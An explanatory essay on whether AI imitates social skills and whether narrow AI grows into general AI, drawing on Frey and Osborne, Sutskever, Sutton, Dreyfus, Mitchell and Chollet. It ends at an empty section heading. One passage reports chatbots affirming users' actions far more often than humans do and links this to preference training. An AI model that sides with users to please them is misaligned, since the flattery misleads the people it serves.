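# Can AI imitate social skills, and does narrow ability grow into general ability?

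## What is claimed and what the terms mean

Soft skills are the abilities people use in dealing with one another: reading emotion, expressing empathy, persuading, negotiating, cooperating and leading. Artificial intelligence (AI) showed little ability of this kind before language models, the text-predicting neural networks on which current chatbots run. Companies now use AI to answer complaints and negotiate with suppliers. A common claim about such systems is that AI already imitates soft skills, and that AI which is good at a few things will become good at most things. These are two separate claims, but in conversation people tend to merge them, taking a chatbot's success at consoling a stranger as a sign that AI will soon do the rest of human work.

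Little more than a decade ago, many experts expected social skill to be among the last things computers would manage. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) named social intelligence, creativity and the handling of irregular objects as the three bottlenecks to automation. Frey and Osborne measured social intelligence using ratings for social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what occupations require. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical classifier on those labels and applied it to 702 occupations. They expected a dishwasher's job to be easier to automate than a public relations specialist's. Their evidence for the social bottleneck was largely the poor record of chatbots. Even in typed conversation, no program had convinced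 the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in passing for human. Frey and Osborne attributed this to the large amount of common sense that people have but cannot easily put into words. They thought computers were unlikely to take over socially demanding jobs "over the next decade or two".

The economist David Deming studied the same skills in relation to pay. His 2015 working paper, *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2017, found that the US labour market rewarded social skills much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. A reader of both papers could reasonably have concluded that social skill was a good and safe investment.

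Frey and Osborne revised the part about safety in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). They granted that chatbots could do many things that had once needed human social intelligence, and they expected call centre operators' jobs to disappear. They thought long relationships that depend on meeting in person would stay with people. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the paper, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they added that they expected the 2013 bottlenecks to keep limiting automation unless there were major breakthroughs.

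### Feeling, expression and effect

Suppose a woman writes to a phone company about her late father's account. The company has sent him three bills since the funeral, and she is angry and upset. A chatbot replies that it is sorry for her loss and sorry that she has had to ask again. It closes the account, refunds the three charges and tells her that no more letters will come.

Whether anything in the system feels sorrow is a question about feeling, and the wording of the reply can't settle it. Whether the reply reads as kind and attentive is a question about expression, which a panel of readers could answer in an afternoon. The effect is what happened to the customer: whether she was calmer afterwards, whether she had to write a fourth time, and whether she kept her own contract with the company.

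At work, feeling concern for someone and expressing it well often don't go together. A call centre agent on the fortieth call of the day may feel nothing and still find the right words, while a colleague who cares deeply may speak so clumsily that the caller hangs up. Expressing concern well doesn't guarantee a good effect either, since a graceful apology makes matters worse if the refund never arrives.

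Much of the popular resistance to the claim that AI can imitate social skills mixes up expression, feeling and effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Five human skills AI still can’t match* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites workplace experts who count empathy, relationship building and conflict resolution among the skills that AI will find hardest to displace. One of them, Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School, argues that "AI can fake having a conscience" without having one. He denies that AI has the feeling but accepts that it can produce the expression, so his argument doesn't count against a claim about imitation. Colleen Adler of the consulting firm Gartner does contradict the claim when she says that the tone of AI does not yet mimic human connection. Iansiti also contradicts it when he says that ten years of a client's trust are hard to transfer to a machine, but that disagreement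 is about effect.

The same story reports that Stanford researchers tested 11 AI systems and found that the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This finding shows why pleasing the user is a poor measure of a good reply. If the customer had been shouting at a shop assistant over a correct bill, a reply that took her side might well have seemed warm to her, but it would not have helped her.

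### Four propositions

The claim divides into four propositions, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. AI systems produce behaviour that people judge to be socially skilled.
2. AI systems get the results that social skill gets.
3. AI systems that are good at a few kinds of task become good at many.
4. Success in social behaviour, and in getting social results, is evidence that AI broadens in this way.

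The proposition about judged behaviour concerns expression, and the natural test is to have people rate replies by humans and machines without knowing which is which. The proposition about results concerns effect, so a test has to measure outcomes, such as whether people changed their minds, made a deal or, as customers, wrote again. A refund, for example, calms many people however the company words its reply, so a fair test has to keep the refund the same and vary the reply.

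The claim about broadening is not specific to dealing with people, and would be tested by scores across many kinds of task. The word "become" is ambiguous. Read literally, it describes a single system that starts out narrow and broadens, but supporters usually offer evidence about a succession of different systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, says that developers once built systems for single tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and notes a "clear trend" towards general-purpose systems. That trend is in what developers build, and Deep Blue itself remained a chess computer.

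The last proposition is about inference, and it is arguably the one everyday arguments rely on most. It can be false even if the other three are true. For example, a chatbot might have learned to console people from the many consoling letters humans have written, while AI became more general for unrelated reasons. The chatbot's skill at consoling would then be no evidence of that broader ability. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that early success is progress toward the goal.

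### Narrow and general

Narrow AI is a system that performs well on one kind of task and cannot do others. General capability here means competence across most kinds of cognitive task, including ones for which nobody trained the system. A system might get from one to the other through generalisation and transfer. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those in training, as when the chatbot handles the dead father's account properly although no such complaint appeared in its training data. Transfer means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. For example, practice at mathematics might make a model better at sorting out a muddled bill. A system can generalise well within one kind of task and show no transfer to others.

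Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a narrow system. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test: a narrow system typically needs people to reprogram or reconfigure it when its context or task changes even a little. If the chessboard had been one column wider, engineers would have had to modify Deep Blue. In contrast, the language model behind the phone company's chatbot needs only a different request to answer the same woman in Portuguese, explain to her what an executor does, or draft her letter to the bank.

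By that test a chatbot is not narrow, and several official bodies agree. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists chatbots among the best-known examples of general-purpose AI. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), uses that term for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows the same usage and gives self-driving cars as its example of narrow systems. But the 2025 report warns against confusing general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system with something like the full range of human abilities.

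Other writers call a system general only if its skill carries over from one task to another, however many tasks it can do. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow, even though the program plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The paper's reason is that AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself and did not use what it knew of one of the three games to learn another. A sceptic can apply the same argument to language models, whose range of skills may only reflect the range of the text they learned from. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued along these lines since 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view as being that test scores measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason.

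The "Levels of AGI" framework (Morris et al., 2023), a widely used attempt at compromise, grades performance and breadth separately. Its table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), lists Deep Blue as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults in one domain. It lists ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", which is general in breadth but only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The next level requires a system to match the median skilled adult across most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the systems of about 2024 had not reached it.

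This scheme has not settled what the terms mean. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes the same framework as placing current systems under "Competent" narrow AI, which does not match the table. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating breadth as a choice between "narrow" and "general" and propose five degrees of it. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) argued that no existing AI was general, because no single system could then both write a child's bedtime story and beat any human at Go.

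Some of this disagreement is over words, since people could agree on what a given chatbot does and still disagree on what to call it. The empirical question is whether a model's competence extends beyond what its training covered, and by how much. The gradings describe models from 2022 to 2024, which newer models have since overtaken, so their assessments of performance are more out of date than their definitions.

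### How developers make a language model

Developers build a current language model in roughly three steps, and each step rewards something different.

The first is text prediction. Developers split a vast body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network guess each token from those before it. The network gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss:

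L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that came next, and p is the probability the network gave it. For example, if the training text reads "I am so sorry for your loss" and the network gave "loss" a probability of 0.8 after the preceding words, that token adds about 0.22 to the total (using natural logarithms). A probability of 0.01 would add about 4.6. Training the network to reduce this total over a very large amount of text pushes it towards whatever regularities help it predict the next token.

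Text prediction rewards a model for matching what people wrote. It therefore exposes the model to a wide range of social behaviour, though indirectly, because people have written many condolences, sales pitches, apologies and quarrels. A system can more easily predict how an angry customer's letter continues if it keeps track of what she knows and wants. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and whether language models have it is a separate dispute. Training on prediction does not favour kindness, because the loss gives a cruel reply in the training text the same weight as a gentle one of the same length.

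Preference training comes next, often under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

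r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the message, y the reply and r the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty. KL measures how far the model in training, π, has drifted from a reference version of itself, π_ref, and β sets how much the drift costs.

This step directly affects social behaviour. Most people would presumably prefer a reply to the bereaved daughter that opens with her father over one that opens with the account number, and training shifts the model towards the replies people prefer. But each reply is scored as soon as it is complete, so the score is not based on whether the daughter felt better or the refund came through. In the terms used above, preference training rewards expression, and it rewards effect only as far as the people comparing the replies could foresee it. The habit of siding with users, which the Stanford researchers measured, is at least what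 one would expect from this training if people like to hear that they are right.

The remaining step is training on checkable answers, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A rule or program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works well for mathematics. If the three bills came to £18.40 each, a program can confirm that the refund should be £55.20. It can't check whether the apology was tactful, so tact doesn't affect the reward.

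An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much the choice of reward matters for conversation. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each with the same algorithm, varying only the source of the prompts and the reward. They then measured how often a judge preferred each copy's replies to a baseline's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation that corrects for length. The untrained model won 4.3% of comparisons. Training on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker raised that to 29.9%, and training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. Using the reward model on the mathematics problems raised it to only 34.3%, so the reward model added little without suitable prompts. The judge was another language model, and the test covers conversation in general rather than consolation or bargaining, so these figures are only weak evidence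 about soft skills.

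## The case that imitation yields social skill and narrow ability broadens

The case for imitation starts with text prediction, the part of training where language models are exposed to most of their social material. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether a system trained to predict what people write could ever surpass them. Sutskever thought it could. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that led to it, he said. Much of the reality behind ordinary writing is people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things, and he held that a system could deduce all of these from text.

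### Predicting what people say

Suppose the training text includes the bereaved daughter's correspondence with the phone company. An agent promised her a refund on Monday, and she writes again on Thursday. If the network's internal state records the promise, the network can assign a high probability to "You said" as her opening words and a low one to "Could you tell me whether". Without that record, it has to spread probability over more possible openings, and its loss goes up. Tracking whether she is angry, and whether she wants the money or an apology, improves its predictions in the same way. A good enough imitator of conversation would therefore have acquired much of what people call social skill.

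Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, looked for signs that this happens. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he claimed that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. He also claimed that these representations shape what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions shape what they say. This second claim matters because a network could carry information about a writer's mood without that information affecting its output.

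Andreas's clearest demonstration is a toy encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

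That is about as good as anyone could do. If the two sets of beliefs are equal in size and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, a perfect reasoner would go wrong only when an O-type author's first five statements all came from the same set. The chance of that is 1 in 16 for an O-type author, or 1 in 48 across all articles, so the highest possible accuracy is about 97.9%. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type, which supports the causal claim.

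Andreas also reviewed experiments on real text. In one from 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit high or low.

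Another experiment used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, the figure rose to 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. The prompts described only the kind of person answering and gave no information about the questions. Sutskever also suggested a more ambitious version of this technique to Patel. If a network is good enough at predicting people, one could ask it what someone of great wisdom would do, and it might extrapolate to a person who has never existed. On this view, a phone company could get an unusually patient complaints agent just by describing one.

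Andreas was more cautious. He wrote that the experiments show "narrow slices" of belief and intention, in English only. Some of his own examples also came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, so text prediction alone may not explain them. That model wrote a coherent story in which Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine to hide the theft. But it also wrote a contradictory one, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, even though her mother had always made it for her.

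The weak point in the argument is the phrase "good enough". Text prediction rewards tracking what people think and feel, but it also rewards any shortcut that works. "I am so sorry" is a safe guess after news of a death, whatever the network has recorded about the mourner. Tracking helps when the formula fails, as with a daughter who couldn't stand her father. Those cases are rare, so they add little to the total loss, and a network could become a very good predictor on average while handling them badly.

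Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), raised a more basic objection in 2025, when he told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This objection is serious for physical work but weaker for conversation, where what happens next is mostly that the other person says something, and a network trained on whole exchanges has had to predict both sides. Sutton also complained that models make no lasting adjustment after wrongly predicting someone's answer, and that complaint applies equally to conversation.

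### General methods and narrow machines

The claim that narrow ability broadens rests on the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that 70 years of research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and eventually someone gets better results with a simpler method that can use more of it. Sutton identified search (trying many possible moves) and learning as two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with computing power.

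His examples come from four fields. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning, which relies on even less built-in knowledge, later beat those statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn their own.

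The essay is about methods, though people often cite it as if it were about machines. The defeated chess researchers complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy. They were wrong, because search proved useful in many areas, though Deep Blue itself stayed narrow. A general method can produce one narrow machine after another. Whether it also produces a general machine is a separate question, and the evidence from two well-known series of systems conflicts.

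The first series began with AlphaGo, which the Google laboratory DeepMind built to play Go, and which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games, and the same method learned Go, chess and shogi when given only the rules. MuZero didn't need the rules either, and DeepMind also used it to learn Atari video games. The series is a clear example of Sutton's lesson, because at each step the designers removed something that people had put in, and the method then worked on more games or played better.

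Yet a network that had learned chess in this way couldn't play Go. Patel raised his friend Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general framework for training specialised players, not a general intelligence itself. Sutton replied that the designers had never set out to make one agent for all the games, and that the underlying idea was completely general. But when Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the transfer a general agent would need, Sutton said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere."

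OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) to predict text. The two had nearly the same design and differed mainly in size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. If someone typed "TL;DR" after an article, GPT-2 would produce a summary, though usually a poor one. GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in the request. Given some English words with their French equivalents, it would translate the next word. The same network could also answer trivia questions and do short sums. OpenAI had not trained it on these as separate tasks, and its internal numbers stayed the same from one task to the next.

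One question in a 2022 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, with Sutskever as guest, was why a system trained on a "single" task seemed to understand so many things. One plausible answer is that predicting text is a broad task. The internet contains translations, sums, summaries and apologies, and a network that predicts all of it has to learn something about each. If so, GPT-3 is good evidence that one system can be broad, but weaker evidence that a narrow system broadens, since GPT-3 was broad from the start. OpenAI also trained it from scratch rather than continuing to train GPT-2.

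Optimists sometimes confuse techniques that generalize with systems that generalize. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), a forum post, replies to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. It argues that narrow tasks are "slightly generalizable" because, after solving chess, researchers could easily apply the same techniques to similar problems, and it says this is how DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero so quickly. The techniques did carry over, but this doesn't answer Mitchell, whose point was about systems.

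The reviewer's other reply is better. The reviewer puts chess programs at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%. On those figures, GPT-3 is a thousandfold improvement on chess programs and needs another hundredfold improvement to reach general intelligence. The reviewer admits that the chess figure comes from a "dumb heuristic", and the GPT-3 figure is no more reliable. Still, the comparison conveys why GPT-3 seemed to many people different in kind from Deep Blue.

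### From social skill to everything else

Everyday versions of the claim take early success with social skill as a sign that the other human strengths will go the same way. In full, the argument looks like this:

1. Social skill is among the hardest human abilities for machines.
2. AI systems already imitate social skill well.
3. Once machines manage one of the hardest abilities, they will soon manage the easier ones.
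4. Therefore AI will soon manage most other human abilities.

The opening premise is easy to confuse with the claim that social skill is among the abilities people prize most. Deming's finding that employers came to pay more for social skills supports that claim but not the premise, because wages depend on how scarce a skill is among people and how much employers want it. Chess shows that an ability people prize can be easier for machines than conversation. People long considered it one of the highest tests of human intellect, yet a machine beat the world champion decades before anyone could build a decent chatbot. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, meaning that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

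There was some evidence that social skill was hard for machines too. Frey and Osborne could point to decades of bad chatbots. The forum reviewer agrees with Mitchell that charades, which any family can play, is harder for AI than Go. Sutton told Patel he was surprised that neural networks succeeded at language, because "language seemed different". So the premise was reasonable, at least for the methods of the time.

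How hard something is for a machine depends on the method and the available data. Written conversation was hard for programs with hand-written rules, but became much easier once networks could learn from an enormous amount of human correspondence. Robotics had no comparable supply of data, and Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that OpenAI had been right to leave the field because there was so little data and no good way to get more. A 2013 ranking of abilities by difficulty would have been a poor guide to the order in which machines acquired them, because text prediction changed that order. Frey and Osborne's list of bottlenecks also included handling irregular objects, and a chatbot's success at writing condolences is no reason to expect a robot to handle such objects well.

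A little probability shows how the arguments interact. Let G be the hypothesis that AI will broaden to most human abilities, and S the observation that it imitates social skill early. By Bayes' rule,

odds of G after seeing S = odds of G before × P(S | G) / P(S | not G)

Someone who starts at even odds on G, and thinks S had a 90% chance if G is true and a 30% chance if it is false, should raise their confidence in G to 75% after seeing S. But if they accept Sutskever's account, on which a good text predictor picks up social behaviour from the text whatever else it can do, they should think S was likely even without G. If they put that chance at 80%, seeing S raises their confidence in G only to about 53%. These numbers are made up, but in general, the better text prediction explains a chatbot's social skill, the less that skill shows about its other abilities.

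A supporter can keep part of the argument by dropping the claim that tasks have a fixed order of difficulty. They could instead argue that AI learns whatever people have recorded themselves doing in great quantity, with social skill as one example. AI would then learn programming and legal drafting more readily than plumbing. This conclusion is more modest than "most things" but easier to defend.

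### Who holds the view now

Some of the people whose arguments support the claim no longer accept all of it, and some never did. Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that with more pre-training, the text-prediction step, "the model gets better at everything, more or less uniformly". That is almost literally the claim that narrow ability broadens. But in the same interview he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem.

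Sutskever explained the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thought current models resemble the first student, because developers drill them on every programming problem they can find. He was also unsure whether text prediction can give models the quick, robust sense of whether things are going well that emotions give people. He described a patient who lost his emotions through brain damage and remained articulate and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose his socks.

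In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality" and contrast this with the narrower successes of game-playing systems (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They also accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think it is unlikely to go far beyond that, because a model that learns from people's judgements can't discover a strategy that those people fail to appreciate.

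Silver and Sutton's remedy is to reward systems for what happens in the world. Instead of having an expert judge a cake recipe, a developer would ask the person who ate the cake. The phone company would reward a reply if the daughter reported feeling better a week later, not because a panel liked the wording. This would train systems directly for their effects, although Silver and Sutton don't discuss soft skills as such.

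They also have their own account of how a single goal could produce broad ability. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, because even a simple goal takes many skills in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that wants nuts has to climb, remember where it buried them and watch for rivals. By the same reasoning, an agent living among people would develop social skill while pursuing almost any goal. This is the purest version of the idea that narrow ability becomes general, but it remains a hypothesis. Silver and Sutton themselves say that reinforcement learning never made the move from simulated games to open-ended reality.

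Both men have since founded companies based on these views. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026, and in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* he compares human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, by September his company, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion and planned to pursue superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can achieve a lot, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Both camps expect AI to become general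 but disagree about whether imitating people is the way to get there.

### What the view predicts

If better prediction makes a model better at everything, scores on different kinds of test should rise together, including scores on tests of empathy or negotiation. Statisticians would look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across tests. Finding one would support the idea but not prove it, because scores would also rise together if developers trained each new model on more data of every kind.

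Transfer is a stricter test. Researchers can take two copies of a model, train one further on mathematics, for example, and see whether it becomes better than the other at settling a quarrel. People who think narrow ability broadens should expect it to. The AlphaZero example suggests it won't, and Sutskever's example of the over-drilled student suggests any gain will be small.

The view also predicts gains on tasks unlike anything in the training data. This is the hardest prediction to check because, as Sutton complained to Patel, nobody outside an AI lab, and perhaps nobody inside one, really knows what a large model was trained on.

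If social skill is a sign of general ability, then among models with similar training, the ones that console and bargain best should also do best on new problems that have nothing to do with people. If they don't, a chatbot's social skill isn't good evidence of its general ability.

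## The case that it does not, and the view that breadth comes unevenly

Both the expectation that early success in AI will spread to everything else and the main objection to it are nearly as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared these predictions with the results. The chess program Simon had worked on played legal but poor chess, and had lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof about the angles of an isosceles triangle that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed, but Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around AD 300.

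### The first-step fallacy

In every branch of the field, Dreyfus saw a striking early success followed by confident predictions and then trouble. Machine translation was the most expensive case. In 1954 a researcher produced a mechanical dictionary that converted text word by word, and many people in the field came to think a working translator was close. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over the next ten years. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that the forecast was wrong because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

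The share of problems solved can be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a project consists of 100 problems, of which 90 take a month each and ten take ten years each. A team that starts with the easy ones will have solved 90% of the problems after seven and a half years, but done only about 7% of the work.

Dreyfus (2012) recalls in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that Bar-Hillel called this kind of optimism the "first step fallacy". Calling something a first step assumes that there is a last step and that the same path leads to it, which Dreyfus compares to assuming that someone who climbs a hill will reach the sky.

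The charge removes one reason to expect success but gives no reason to expect failure. It is a fallacy to conclude from a chatbot's condolences alone that AI will soon run the whole complaints department. But someone who has watched AI get past several obstacles that critics had named in advance has an ordinary inductive argument, which may be weak but isn't the same mistake.

In 1965, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas to show where computers would fail. He thought digital computers could handle simple association, such as looking up words one at a time, and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, but would make only a little progress with complex formal problems such as chess. He called everyday activities that depend on context "totally intractable" for them, and his most striking example was the use of natural language. Consoling the bereaved daughter would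 have fallen in this last area.

Deep Blue and language models have since crossed both of these boundaries. Seymour Papert was already making fun of such predictions in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He chose as the best of them Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus was partly right, because he was attacking programs made of explicit rules and thought people learn to use language from examples instead, which is roughly how neural networks learned to use it. But he also thought no digital computer could learn this way, and neural networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus's list of things computers can't do has held up about as poorly as Simon's predictions of what they would soon do, but Bar-Hillel's point about inference still stands.

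### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, used Dreyfus's work to help explain why AI research keeps going through cycles of optimism and disappointment. She blamed four fallacies:

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. A program has a human ability if its designers named part of it after that ability.
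4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body, emotions or a social life.

The idea that narrow and general ability lie on a continuum is another form of the first-step fallacy. Mitchell's examples run from Deep Blue to GPT-3, which was called a "step toward general intelligence". Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle was common sense, by which she meant vast knowledge of how objects and people behave and the ability to use it in new situations.

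A continuum from narrow to general ability needs a common scale. If there is one, running the complaints department takes more of the same ability as writing a good letter of condolence, and better letters are progress towards running the department. But whoever runs the department also has to notice that the daughter's three bills came from a fault in the billing software, decide whom to tell, and check next month that someone has fixed it. If those tasks need abilities that letter-writing doesn't, an AI could learn to write perfect letters without getting any closer to doing the rest of the job. The forum reviewer who gave percentages for chess programs and GPT-3 assumed the common scale that Mitchell disputes.

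Mitchell did not prove that no such scale exists. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so something like a common scale describes differences among people. Researchers would have to measure AI systems to find out whether one also describes differences among them.

The fallacy about names bears most directly on soft skills. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers would call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that the program understood. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested naming the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether the researchers could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. The same thing happens in ordinary speech. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell spoke, gives the example of a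 program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and then suppose that it reads much as humans do.

Suppose the phone company had named its consoling software G0034. The company knows that when a letter mentions a death, G0034 usually produces a reply that people find kind. Nobody would conclude from this that G0034 can tell when a customer says she is fine but isn't, or that it will hold back a sales offer until a better time or tell her gently that the fourth bill is correct. If the company calls the software "empathy", all of these seem to follow, because they often go together in people.

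Names of tests can mislead in the same way. Mitchell pointed out that machines had outscored people on well-known tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, and that headlines then said computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only limited versions of those abilities, and machines could pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A high score on a test of "emotional intelligence" calls for the same caution.

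Under McDermott's rule, evidence could still justify the word "empathy", so a critic who would refuse it whatever G0034 did would no longer be applying the rule. The objection also does not apply to claims about results. If customers who get G0034's letters are calmer and write again less often, that is true whatever the software is called.

### Skill and what it cost to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) explains why a machine may have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability to learn, and we can expect that ability to help them with other tasks. A chess program got its skill in another way, so we can't expect the same of it. Chollet writes that general abilities make it possible to master chess, but "there is no clear path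 from the specific to the general".

The same reasoning applies to condolence letters. A call centre agent who writes well to the bereaved probably learned to do so from a modest number of letters and some losses of her own, so her manager could reasonably trust her with a difficult phone call. A language model learned from more letters than she could read in a lifetime, so an equally good letter from the model is weaker evidence that it could handle the call.

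Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, for systems that reach the same level of skill, it is the average over a range of tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge built into a system, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience prepared the system for. Suppose two systems learn to answer complaints equally well, and the generalisation difficulty is the same for both. Each starts with one unit of relevant knowledge, but one needs one unit of experience to learn the task and the other needs 99. By this measure the first is 50 times as intelligent, even though customers get equally good replies from both.

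On this definition, developers can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise, either by building in the answer, as chess programmers did, or by adding training data. Chollet gives the extreme example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one on record and repeats the action stored with it. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while generalising hardly at all. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

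Chollet distinguishes local, broad and extreme generalisation. A chatbot that handles a new complaint of a familiar kind shows local generalisation. Broad generalisation would mean handling a whole field of activity, including situations its developers had not foreseen. Extreme generalisation, of which people are his main example, extends to entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 he thought, on the evidence, that deep learning achieved local generalisation. He allowed that methods derived from it might do better, but said that high skill alone could never show that they did.

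A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test his definition of intelligence, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may end up measuring a talent for that kind of puzzle.

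The definition also matters more to some people than to others. Chollet himself says that performance on a task is a good measure of success for anyone who wants only that task done. A phone company that wants only good letters needn't care how many letters the model learned from, but that number matters a great deal if the company is about to give the model the rest of the department's work because its letters are good.

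### What has weakened since 2021

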